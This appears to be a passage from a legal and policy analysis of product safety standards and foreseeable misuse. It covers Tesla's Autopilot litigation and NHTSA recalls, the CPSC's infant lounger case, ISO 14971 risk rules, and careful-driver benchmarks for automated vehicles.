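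Whether the second premise holds depends on the numbers. In an invented example, a company sells 10,000 saws, and an interlock that stops the blade when the guard is off would add $30 to each, or $300,000 in total. Owners of 1,000 saws remove the guard, one in 100 of them loses a finger, and each injury costs $100,000. If the interlock prevents six of the ten injuries, it saves $600,000 and is worth fitting. If only 100 owners remove the guard, it saves $60,000, which is less than it costs, and the 9,900 owners who leave the guard on pay for a device they don't need.

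The European Commission accepts that cost matters, but gives it less weight as injuries get worse. Cost is more relevant when the injury is minor and the person fully recovers. When a risk is fatal and a solution exists, the barrier to omitting it because of cost is "extremely high". Manufacturers do not have to use solutions that are still at the research stage.

Besides adding to the price, a safeguard that gets in the way gives people a reason to defeat it. A carpenter will be tempted to take off a guard that hides the cut, and the maker will have helped to cause the misuse. The best remedy may be a transparent guard rather than a stronger bolt. EU rules address this problem by requiring guards to obstruct the view of the work as little as possible.

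The third premise is well supported, but the same evidence weakens the second. ISO/IEC rank warnings last because people may not follow them, and add that unnecessary information makes the essential warnings less effective. But they also say that people get round even well-designed guards. A warning can be enough for a trained professional who meets a rare danger and has time to act, but it does little to prevent reflexive misuse and nothing to stop a toddler who cannot read.

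The argument is therefore strongest for the dropped phone and the child. It is weaker for the removed guard. There, the maker should have to pay if a convenient, affordable design would have kept the guard in place, and the employer should pay if it ordered the guard's removal. The argument is weakest for the steering-wheel weight, because the driver has spent money to defeat a safeguard. Even then, the maker should have to respond once it learns of the trick and has an affordable way to detect it. If the driver also defeats the detection, for example by covering the cabin camera, most of the blame should pass to the driver.

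## Misuse before courts and regulators

When a company leaves some kind of user behaviour out of its safety analysis, it takes the risk that a court or regulator will later blame the company instead of the user. Early US cases on this question depended on the meaning of the word *intended*.

### What a car is for

Roy Evans died when another car struck the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon. His widow sued General Motors (GM), arguing that the car's X-shaped frame lacked the side rails that protected people in competing models. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected her claim two to one. The majority accepted that GM could foresee collisions but held that "the intended purpose of an automobile does not include its participation in collisions". The majority added that GM also knew people sometimes drove into water, yet nobody expected it to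 fit pontoons.

The federal appeals court in St. Louis disagreed two years later in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). In a head-on collision, the steering column of Erling Larsen's Chevrolet Corvair had shot backwards into his head. The judges thought GM's idea of intended use was much too narrow. People don't buy cars to crash them, but the judges cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars would at some point be in an accident that injured or killed someone. GM therefore had to take reasonable care to limit injuries, though it did not have to build a crash-proof car. It was liable only for the harm its design added. If a crash would have broken the driver's arm anyway and the steering column also fractured his skull, GM would be liable for the skull fracture but not the broken arm.

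Most courts followed *Larsen*, and the Chicago court abandoned *Evans* in 1977. But the remark about pontoons in *Evans* raised a fair objection, since a lawyer can argue that almost anything is foreseeable. *Larsen* avoids the problem because cars hit each other every day but rarely end up in water, and because the duty of reasonable care lets a court consider what a precaution costs.

### Overloaded trucks

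The same question came up in a recall case in the early 1970s. NHTSA wanted GM to notify the owners of about 200,000 Chevrolet and GMC pickups, built between 1960 and 1965, that their wheels could break. GM blamed owners who had overloaded the trucks, often with heavy camper bodies.

In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), usually called the *Wheels* case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation included abuse and poor maintenance that the maker could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary age and wear did not count. The government did not have to identify the engineering flaw behind the failures. GM had to prove any claim that owners had abused the trucks in ways it could not reasonably have foreseen.

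Suppose 100 wheels had broken: 15 on trucks within the load limit, 70 on trucks whose campers were somewhat too heavy, and 15 on trucks carrying twice the limit. If only correct use counted, NHTSA could count 15 failures. Under the court's definition, it could count at least 85, and GM would have to show that nobody could have expected the other 15 to exclude them.

Counting foreseeable abuse when deciding whether a product is defective is easier to justify in a recall than in a lawsuit. An owner who overloaded his truck receives no damages from a recall, and the recall protects other people on the road, who had no say in how he loaded it.

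### Twenty-three strikeouts

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the Key Largo case raises the old question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in June 2025.

George McGee bought his Model S in early 2019, partly for a 100-mile commute he drove two or three times a week. He had Autopilot on for at least 84% of his driving time. Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. If a driver ignored three warnings to hold the wheel, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

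McGee had 23 Autopilot strikeouts in three months. He had found that he could often clear one by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive, and on average he had Autopilot running again in two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash he had had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another.

On Card Sound Road, Autopilot limited the car's speed to 45 miles an hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. About a minute before the crash, the screen displayed a message that cruise control would not brake, but the car kept steering itself. Then McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert.

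McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that he knew driving safely was his job but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

### What the judge decided

Judge Beth Bloom had to decide which experts could testify and whether the plaintiffs had enough evidence for a trial. She did not decide whether the car was defective.

Tesla relied heavily on the SAE guidance that leaves a Level 2 driver to decide when to use the system. It argued that a car was not defective merely because it let an irresponsible driver choose badly. The plaintiffs' experts relied on another SAE term, the operational design domain. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, while Card Sound Road had cross traffic, cyclists, sharp curves and no central divider. The experts said it was a design defect that Tesla let Autopilot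 engage there even though the car could detect what class of road it was on.

Bloom let the jury hear that theory. She pointed out that under the same SAE guidance, only a Level 5 system can operate without a limited domain. She reasoned that even if the driver is responsible for the car, using the system outside the conditions it was designed for is probably more dangerous. Tesla also did not always leave the choice to the driver, since Autosteer would not engage with a door open, the seat belt unfastened or the car traveling above 90 miles an hour. Under Florida law, following an industry standard was evidence that the design was sound, but not conclusive proof.

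This was a sensible way to treat Level 2. SAE calls its levels descriptive rather than normative, and technical rather than legal. Level 2 means that the driver must supervise the car, but the label is not evidence that drivers can keep doing so for a hundred miles.

The ruling also makes it riskier for a carmaker to rely on a strict manual to get careless driving classified as feature abuse, which ISO 21448 excludes. In Bloom's court, the plaintiffs could see from the manual exactly where Autopilot was not supposed to work, and could then ask why Tesla had not enforced its own limit.

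A second alleged defect was weak driver monitoring. Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction specialist, proposed that each strikeout should have locked McGee out of Autopilot for a week. He argued that McGee would then either have paid more attention to keep Autopilot or probably have been driving without it on the day of the crash. Tesla replied that week-long lockouts would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been locked out that day. Bloom found this persuasive but thought it concerned the weight of Moore's opinion, which was for the jury to judge. She noted that Tesla had since adopted a week-long suspension itself.

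On the warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a crash, which was less obvious. A caption in a 2016 Tesla advertisement said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and in a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. No evidence showed that McGee had seen the advertisement, but the legal test was what an ordinary consumer would believe. Tesla's publicity thus helped determine which dangers counted as obvious, much as publicity had helped set the intended use in the 1990 edition of Guide 51.

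McGee had never read the manual, which in Florida usually defeats a claim that its warnings were inadequate. But drivers could read it only on the car's touchscreen, and the plaintiffs' other expert, the automation researcher Mary Cummings, testified that it was hard to find there. A jury could therefore blame Tesla for his failure to read it. The display messages told him to keep his hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom classed them as instructions rather than warnings.

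Tesla won on some other definitions. It had labelled the software "Beta", and Moore thought this exposed McGee to significant risk. Bloom excluded Moore's opinion because Moore had not explained why beta software was more dangerous, or shown that carmakers agreed on what the word meant. Cummings could still testify about it, because Tesla had challenged only Moore on the point.

The plaintiffs could measure Autopilot against SAE's definition of *operational design domain*, but the industry had no agreed definition of *beta*, so Tesla faced less risk from using that word. Carmakers may well prefer to describe unfinished software with terms that no standards committee has defined.

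The plaintiffs also argued that a mistake in AI software might be a manufacturing defect, since experts had not yet worked out how to classify such errors. Bloom dismissed that claim because nothing suggested that McGee's copy of Autopilot differed from anyone else's.

### The verdict and Tesla's case against it

In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

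Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It was most convincing on automatic braking. Florida juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and in 2019 emergency braking was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Tesla had tested top-rated 2019 cars in similar conditions, and none avoided a collision. McGee's Tesla had detected the SUV only through "shadow mode", software that collects data for future features and cannot operate the brakes. Cars that braked for objects beside the road might often stop unnecessarily and be hit from behind. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, and few drivers would expect a car to brake while they were doing that.

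Tesla was less convincing about where Autopilot should work. It pointed out that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and that only one, a Cadillac, restricted it to particular roads. Cadillac's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it arguably needed a stricter limit. Tesla added that restricting Autopilot would take a safety feature away from responsible drivers. But its manual already told drivers not to use Autosteer on roads like this one. That warning was bad advice if the feature made such roads safer. If it didn't, drivers would have lost little had Tesla enforced the warning.

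Causation was a weakness in the plaintiffs' case. McGee had braked to a stop at the same sign dozens of times, and both experts conceded that he might have crashed without Autopilot. Tesla said the system had detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so a stricter check for hands would have changed nothing. Bloom thought this illustrated the problem, since McGee was holding the wheel without watching the road, and a camera might have detected that. But the plaintiffs only had to show that a better design would more likely than not have prevented the crash, a standard that gives a jury considerable discretion.

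The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that such verdicts act as an "innovation tax", because a company that adds one safety feature may have to pay for not adding three more. Almost any such feature will lead someone to take more risks. The Chamber's argument is stronger against the $200 million in punitive damages than against the $42.6 million in compensation. A company that pays a third of the cost of a crash still has good reason to sell a feature that prevents many other crashes, but an unpredictable punishment several times larger could change that.

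Insurance Journal reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Those three states have sided with Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they asked the court in July to throw out the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio, which would make the total about $85 million.

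Industry standards matter most in the dispute over punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court refused in February 2025 to allow them over another fatal Autopilot crash, because the evidence indicated that the system was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards. Tesla says that federal judges must follow that decision. Bloom found that case different because the plaintiffs before her had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have limited Autopilot's use. The federal accident investigator had recommended such limits in 2017, and Tesla never replied. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that jurors who thought the driver mainly responsible had no basis for punishing Tesla. This doesn't follow, since a company can cause a minority of the harm and still have knowingly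 ignored a danger.

Tesla also wants a new trial because jurors heard about Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes and its handling of the crash data, all of which it considers irrelevant and prejudicial. The objection about the data became harder to make in October 2025, when, according to Electrek, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

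Legislators could make the appeal less important for future cases. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Trials that Tesla won

In 2019, Justine Hsu was using Autopilot on a city street in Los Angeles when her Tesla Model S swerved into the median and the airbag broke her jaw. She sued Tesla, which cited the instruction in its manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. The jury found for Tesla in April 2023. Jurors later told reporters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

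The manual's restriction helped Tesla in Los Angeles but hurt it in Miami. One likely reason is that Hsu was driving and had ignored the warning, whereas the victims in Key Largo were standing beside a parked car and had never agreed to the restriction. The Florida plaintiffs also had a log of 23 strikeouts, which showed Tesla's software had repeatedly recorded the Key Largo driver's inattention and let him continue.

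Tesla won again in October 2023 in Riverside County, California. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway at about 65 miles an hour and hit a palm tree, killing him and badly injuring his two passengers. The passengers were as blameless as the victims in Key Largo, but their case depended on a claim that the car had steered itself off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect, by nine votes to three. Being an innocent victim therefore isn't enough to win, and arguing that the maker should have expected the driver's mistake seems to work better than arguing that the machine malfunctioned. However, three verdicts based on different facts are weak evidence of a pattern.

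Few other juries will be able to confirm it while Tesla keeps settling lawsuits. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that in September 2026 the company settled a suit over a driver who died when his Model S hit a fire engine in California. The judge in that case had already called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading".

### NHTSA and the inattentive driver

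In September 2016, NHTSA warned carmakers in enforcement guidance that an automated system may pose an unreasonable risk if its design does not safeguard against driver distraction or inattention that the maker could reasonably foresee. The guidance applied the approach of the *Wheels* case to software, treating foreseeable distraction as that case had treated foreseeable overloading of trucks. Four months later, however, the agency closed its first Autopilot investigation, into a 2016 death in Florida, without finding a defect.

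The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened another investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered about 830,000 cars. The agency said at the time that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable.

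NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and in April 2024 described patterns in 467 of them:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver's steering inadvertently switched Autosteer off | 111 |
| The Tesla left the road where the surface was slippery | 145 |

Fourteen people died in the 211 frontal crashes. NHTSA took the crashes as evidence that Autopilot did not keep drivers attentive, though a defence lawyer could use the same data to blame the 211 drivers. The agency concluded that Tesla's system was easy to engage and invited confidence, but had weak checks on the driver. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, NHTSA also found the name "Autopilot" misleading and noted that other companies generally used more modest words such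 as "assist".

These counts leave out how far the cars drove and how often inattentive drivers crash ordinary cars, so they do not show that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. That gap would be serious in a study of whether Autopilot saves lives, but it matters less for a recall, because the *Wheels* definition requires a significant number of failures rather than a worse record than other vehicles. A feature can prevent many crashes and still have a flaw that causes others the maker could cheaply avoid.

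In December 2023, before NHTSA had finished its investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars (recall 23V-838). The defect report stated that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall. Its software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cummings thought this remedy would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from using Autosteer that day.

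The update still did not confine Autopilot to the roads Tesla had designed it for. When NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, and it told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A driver like McGee, who had learned to clear a strikeout in minutes, would probably reverse it.

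### The baby lounger

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had less success with a similar argument. In February 2022 it brought an administrative case against Leachco, a small Oklahoma company that had sold about 180,000 Podsters, cushioned loungers for babies. Leachco warned parents to use the Podster only while the baby was awake and supervised. The agency's lawyers argued that parents would predictably let babies sleep in it and that its soft sides could block a baby's breathing. They cited two deaths, and later a third.

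The CPSC's regulation lists misuse and its foreseeability among the factors that help determine whether a product has a defect. Foreseeable misuse therefore counts against a product but does not by itself prove a defect. In July 2024 an administrative law judge ruled that the agency's lawyers had not proved a defect that created a substantial hazard. The lawyers appealed to the commissioners.

The misuse is hard to call unforeseeable. A tired parent leaving a sleeping baby in a lounger is at least as predictable as a driver reaching for a phone, and the baby is never to blame. But the agency's evidence, three deaths complicated by other hazards, was much weaker than NHTSA's hundreds of crashes. One baby, for example, had been sharing a bed with adults, which is risky even without a lounger.

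The Podster was also harder to fix than Autopilot. Tesla could change Autopilot's alerts with a software update and still sell it, but the softness that made the Podster dangerous for a sleeping baby also made it comfortable for one who was awake. In October 2024 the CPSC adopted a mandatory standard for infant support cushions that sets a firmness test and limits the incline. Under a rule like that, the agency can test a cushion without having to prove how parents will use it.

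## Tolerable and unreasonable risk

The CPSC's firmness test for infant cushions sets a limit on softness that applies to every manufacturer. The general safety standards contain no such limits. They define safety as the absence of too much risk and leave others to decide how much risk that is.

### Two adjectives for one limit

In 1990, ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". It treated estimating a risk as a scientific task, and judging whether the risk was acceptable as a separate one that depended on the society concerned. The 1999 edition shortened the definition to "freedom from unacceptable risk" and defined *tolerable risk* separately. It therefore used "unacceptable" to define safety and "tolerable" in the instructions for achieving it. The 2014 edition put "tolerable" into the definition of safety and added a note that "acceptable" and "tolerable"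 are synonyms.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. It calls a risk tolerable if people put up with it for the sake of a benefit and expect someone to keep it under control, and acceptable if they are content to leave it alone. A committee that treats the words as synonyms may find it easier to stop reducing a risk once it is merely tolerable.

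In 2014, ISO and IEC also dropped "benefit to the user" from the 1999 list of factors that determine the tolerable level of risk, but kept cost-effectiveness. A committee can still allow a heart pump more risk than a toy, because the guide refers to the demands a product has to meet, but the guide no longer contains a direct instruction to consider what the user gains.

None of the three editions explains how to determine society's current values. The later two suggest comparing a product with similar ones. This method is inexpensive and practical, but it has the same weakness as evidence of industry custom in court, because a danger that every product shares will look tolerable.

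### Society's morals or the maker's own file

Carmakers' standards refer to *unreasonable* risk instead. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 26262 defines this as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context under "valid societal moral concepts". The definition does not specify who makes that judgment or which moral concepts are valid. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and the grade determines how much they must do about it. The standards committee therefore made much of the moral judgment when it designed the grading scheme, and engineers can apply the scheme without considering society's moral concepts.

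Under UL 4600, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. A vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, which the company writes, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the same safety case. A company could decide that its robotaxis may kill two people per 100 million miles, show that they kill no more than that, and call them safe.

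UL 4600's definition may be more useful to outsiders than ISO 26262's, even though ISO 26262's sounds stricter. If a company states a limit such as "two deaths per 100 million miles", a regulator can object to the number and a plaintiff's lawyer can show it to a jury. A company that only asserts that its risks are reasonable by society's standards gives them much less to use. This advantage depends on the company stating its limit clearly and on outsiders seeing the safety case.

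### "As far as possible" for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers had a similar freedom until the European Commission objected. Their risk management standard, ISO 14971, expressly left manufacturers to decide what risk was acceptable. An annex to the 2007 edition described reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which lets a manufacturer stop when the next improvement would cost too much for what it achieves. The EU's medical device directives required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", yet devices that met the standard were presumed to conform to the directives.

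In October 2010 a routine review of ISO 14971 ended with a broad majority in favour of keeping it. The Commission raised a formal objection the next month, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). European standards bodies could have written different requirements for Europe, but manufacturers would then have had to follow two standards. CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), the new European edition, kept the international text "without any modification". It added annexes listing seven "content deviations", points on which the standard differed, or could seem to differ, from the law.

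Under the annexes, makers could not ignore negligible risks or apply their own threshold of acceptability before reducing a risk. They had to weigh all the risks together against the device's benefits, even if they considered each risk acceptable. They also had to combine safer design, protective measures and information for users, and could stop early only if a further measure would not improve safety. The standard also deviated from the directives by describing inherently safe design and construction less precisely.

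The other two deviations were the most contentious. Under the annexes, makers could not use cost as a reason to stop reducing a risk, and could not count warnings or other information given to users as reducing it. Guide 51 includes warnings among the remedies, though it ranks them last.

An invented example shows how the rules on cost could lead to different designs. A company plans to sell 10,000 infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein. Without further precautions, air bubbles in the tubes would seriously injure four patients over the pumps' lifetime, and each injury would cost $500,000.

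| Measure | Total cost | Effect | ALARP | As far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bubble sensor | $500,000 | Prevents two injuries | Fit it | Fit it |
| A second, independent sensor | $5 million | Prevents one more injury | Leave it out | Fit it |
| An alarm that stops the pump at the tiniest bubble | $100,000 | Prevents the last injury, but interrupted treatment injures three other patients | Leave it out | Leave it out |

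The second sensor costs ten times as much as the injury it prevents, so a maker following ALARP would leave it out. Under the Commission's reading, the maker has to fit it because it prevents the injury.

That reading can increase injuries if hospitals have fixed budgets. Suppose a health service has $20 million to replace 10,000 old pumps, which together would injure ten patients on average. New pumps with one sensor cost $2,000 each, so the service can replace all the old ones, and expected injuries fall to 2. Pumps with two sensors cost $2,500 each, so it can buy only 8,000 and must keep 2,000 old ones. The new pumps would then injure 0.8 patients on average and the old ones 2. The second sensor therefore raises expected injuries from 2 to 2.8.

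The companies that certify devices for the EU market, known as notified bodies, raised the same concern about affordability in 2014. They also relied on a recital in the main directive, under which the directive's requirements must take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". That recital is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that cost may not be considered at all.

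The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group proposed a compromise under which a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk once it had met the requirements of a harmonised standard for that kind of device. If no such standard existed, it could use another recognised standard or, failing that, its own documented criteria based on medical practice and the state of the art. It would have to weigh the overall risk against the benefit in every case, but could count instructions that help users avoid a danger as risk reduction. The group accepted that cost would always influence decisions but did not want manufacturers to trade safety for business advantage.

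The Commission did not accept the paper. Twelve of the working group's 18 members came from manufacturers or their trade associations, which may explain why the compromise returned so much discretion to manufacturers. The Commission had reason to be wary, since a company that both estimates a safeguard's cost and sets the cost limit can easily conclude that the safeguard is too expensive.

The EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation settled much of the dispute. It still requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible, but specifies that this means "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". That limit clearly excludes the oversensitive alarm, which does more harm than good. The second sensor is probably still compulsory, because the definition refers to benefit and risk but not to price.

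ISO then published a new edition of the standard in December 2019, which lists both ALARP and the EU's formula among the policies a maker can adopt. *Relationship between the revised risk management standard and European regulatory requirements*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that the European edition came out without its annexes because comments on them were taking time to resolve. An amendment added them in December 2021, again without changing the technical content. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* explains that the maker's policy must now produce criteria that comply with the EU regulations, whose definitions override those in the standard. The Commission cited the amended standard in the Official Journal in May 2022.

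Manufacturers kept a single worldwide standard, ISO 14971, and still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. But a company that chooses to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) can conform to the standard in every country and still break EU law.

### Was the knitting factory safe?

British workplace law has long used the phrase "reasonably practicable". The statute at issue in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) combined that phrase with the word "safe".

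Mrs Baker started work at a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire in 1971, when she was 15. For 18 years the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over the working day. It slightly damaged her hearing and played a small part in her tinnitus. The Factories Act 1961 required every workplace to be made and kept safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and she argued that hers had not been.

Her employer relied on a 1972 government code of practice, which set a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Each extra three decibels doubles the sound energy, so noise at the limit carried about three times the energy of the noise in her factory. But the code contained a warning that the limit would not remove all risk, because some people's ears are more sensitive than others'. Another knitting company, Pretty Polly, had a table based on a 1975 ISO standard, in which the risk of hearing damage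 after 20 years was 6% at 85 decibels and 16% at 90.

The committees that wrote the technical standards had declined to choose a limit. ISO left it to "competent authorities". A 1976 British standard gave a method for estimating how many people would lose hearing at a given noise level, but referred readers to the government's code for the tolerable level. Of these documents, only the code set a limit for employers.

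The Court of Appeal held that a workplace was either safe or unsafe, and that this could not change with time. It awarded Mrs Baker two-thirds of £5,000, for her exposure from 1978 onwards. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by three to two. Lord Mance wrote that judges must assess safety by "the general knowledge and standards of the times". Lord Dyson thought that a clear official code, based on up-to-date expert advice, was likely to settle which risks were acceptable. Her factory had been safe by those standards, so the meaning of "safe" in the 1961 Act depended on a number chosen in 1972.

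Lord Dyson did not treat codes as a complete defence to negligence. An employer might not be able to rely on a code that heavy lobbying had weakened, that reflected an industry's fatalism about injuries, or that had fallen behind the science. An employer also could not rely on a code if it knew more about the risk than the code reflected. Pretty Polly and Courtaulds, another large textile group, had understood the risk below 90 decibels by early 1983, and the majority held that they should have acted on it by 1985. The trial judge had admitted that it was unattractive for companies with safety departments to be worse off than those that "wallow in relative ignorance".

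Lord Kerr, dissenting, would have assessed safety using present-day knowledge. What the employer could have known would have mattered only in deciding whether precautions were reasonably practicable. This matters because the employer has to prove that a precaution was not practicable, whereas under the majority's approach the worker must first prove that the workplace was unsafe by the standards of the time. A critic quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Safety is not an 'unchanging concept'* called the majority's approach "absurd", because a worker injured by noise was evidently not safe.

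The majority's approach is sensible for dangers that nobody knew about. It is less convincing here because the code disclosed the risk, and the trial judge had found that cost was never a valid reason for failing to offer ear protection below 90 decibels. An engineer who testified for the employers agreed that he advised companies on how to comply with the code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm. Still, employers need to know when they have done enough, and few would follow an official limit that gave them no protection in court. Lord Dyson's exceptions are a reasonable answer to this, at least for workers who can find out how the committee chose its limit.

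### The careful driver

Regulators of automated vehicles have tried to avoid setting a numerical limit on risk by comparing the vehicle with a human driver. In January 2026 a United Nations working party adopted draft rules that require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

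The global rules for autonomous vehicles consist of two instruments under separate treaties. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a guide by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, notes that Canada has to implement one of them through its own regulations. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the text on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

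Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar benchmark. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. The government began gathering evidence for the statement in June 2025 and at that time planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

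The word "careful" makes the test harder to pass than a comparison with the average driver. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people per 100 million miles, and drunk, drowsy or reckless drivers cause 40 of those injuries while driving a tenth of the miles. The careful drivers cause the other 60 over 90 million miles, a rate of about 67 per 100 million. A robotaxi fleet that injures 80 people per 100 million miles is safer than the average driver but fails the test.

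This benchmark gives clear answers in some cases, such as the Cruise dragging, where the standards' definitions do not. A careful driver who had just hit a pedestrian would find out where she was before moving the car. A careful driver would also try to make room for a fire engine. Juries already apply this kind of reasoning to human drivers in negligence cases.

Comparison with human drivers works less well for failures that no single driver could cause. Koopman and Widen describe groups of robotaxis that became stranded, once reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. They also doubt that companies can find a fair human baseline. Even with a good baseline, evidence about deaths accumulates slowly. If careful drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without killing anyone before its maker could be 95% confident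 that its death rate was lower.

A human benchmark can also be too lenient, because machines can have abilities that people lack. A careful driver may be unable to see a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, but a car with a $50 heat sensor might detect her easily. A company that omitted the sensor could match the careful driver and still expose pedestrians to an unreasonable risk. The UN was therefore right to require both tests, although the second again raises the question of how much a maker must spend.

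The authorities must also decide whether a vehicle has to match the careful driver in every situation or only on average. A robotaxi that brakes perfectly on highways but is slow to notice children near schools could meet the average standard but not the stricter one. In September 2026, UN delegates were considering a revised draft of the guidance for interpreting their rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In Britain, ministers could settle this question in their statement of safety principles.

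## Who writes the definitions, and whom they favour

British ministers and UN delegates answer to governments for how they define careful driving. Experts who write technical standards mostly answer to an employer, often a company whose products the definitions will cover. That may explain why the definitions come out as they do, but there are other explanations, some from judges and some based on the nature of engineering work.

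### Firms, courts and engineers

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied ISO, IEC and the body that writes international accounting rules in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They argued that to influence a standard, a company needs early notice of the project and a national standards body that can carry its position to the international level, as well as technical skill. By their account, European companies had an advantage over American ones at ISO and IEC, because a European country typically has one national body with close ties to industry, while American standards organisations compete with one another.

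Firms can have this influence without acting in bad faith. The kettle maker could prevent 400 scalds a year by spending $1 on each of a million kettles. If the committee decided that makers need not expect children to pull cords, the company would save $1 million a year, enough to send an engineer to every meeting. The engineer may sincerely believe that parents should watch their children. Nobody attends on behalf of the 400 children, because they don't yet know that they will be scalded.

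US civil rights law bans discrimination at work but leaves much of its meaning open. Employers responded with policies and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from company to company, and judges came to treat them as signs of compliance. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, because the law takes its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. In about a thousand federal opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred to such procedures more often over time, and were most likely to do so when the worker had little power. If the same thing happens with product standards, a carmaker's usual practice could become a committee's definition, which courts could then use to decide what counts as reasonable care.

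The third explanation is that engineers need definitions they can work with. *Engineering Rules*, by the historian JoAnne Yates and the political scientist Craig Murphy, describes how engineers created a process for setting useful standards that governments were rarely willing to set and markets would have taken longer to produce. Committee members have limited time, a deadline and a voting rule that lets a minority block the text. A narrow definition that every laboratory can test against gets through this process more easily than a broad one that attracts objections.

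Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' influence | Wording changes when the membership changes, and follows proposals that save firms money | A committee full of firms widens the makers' duties |
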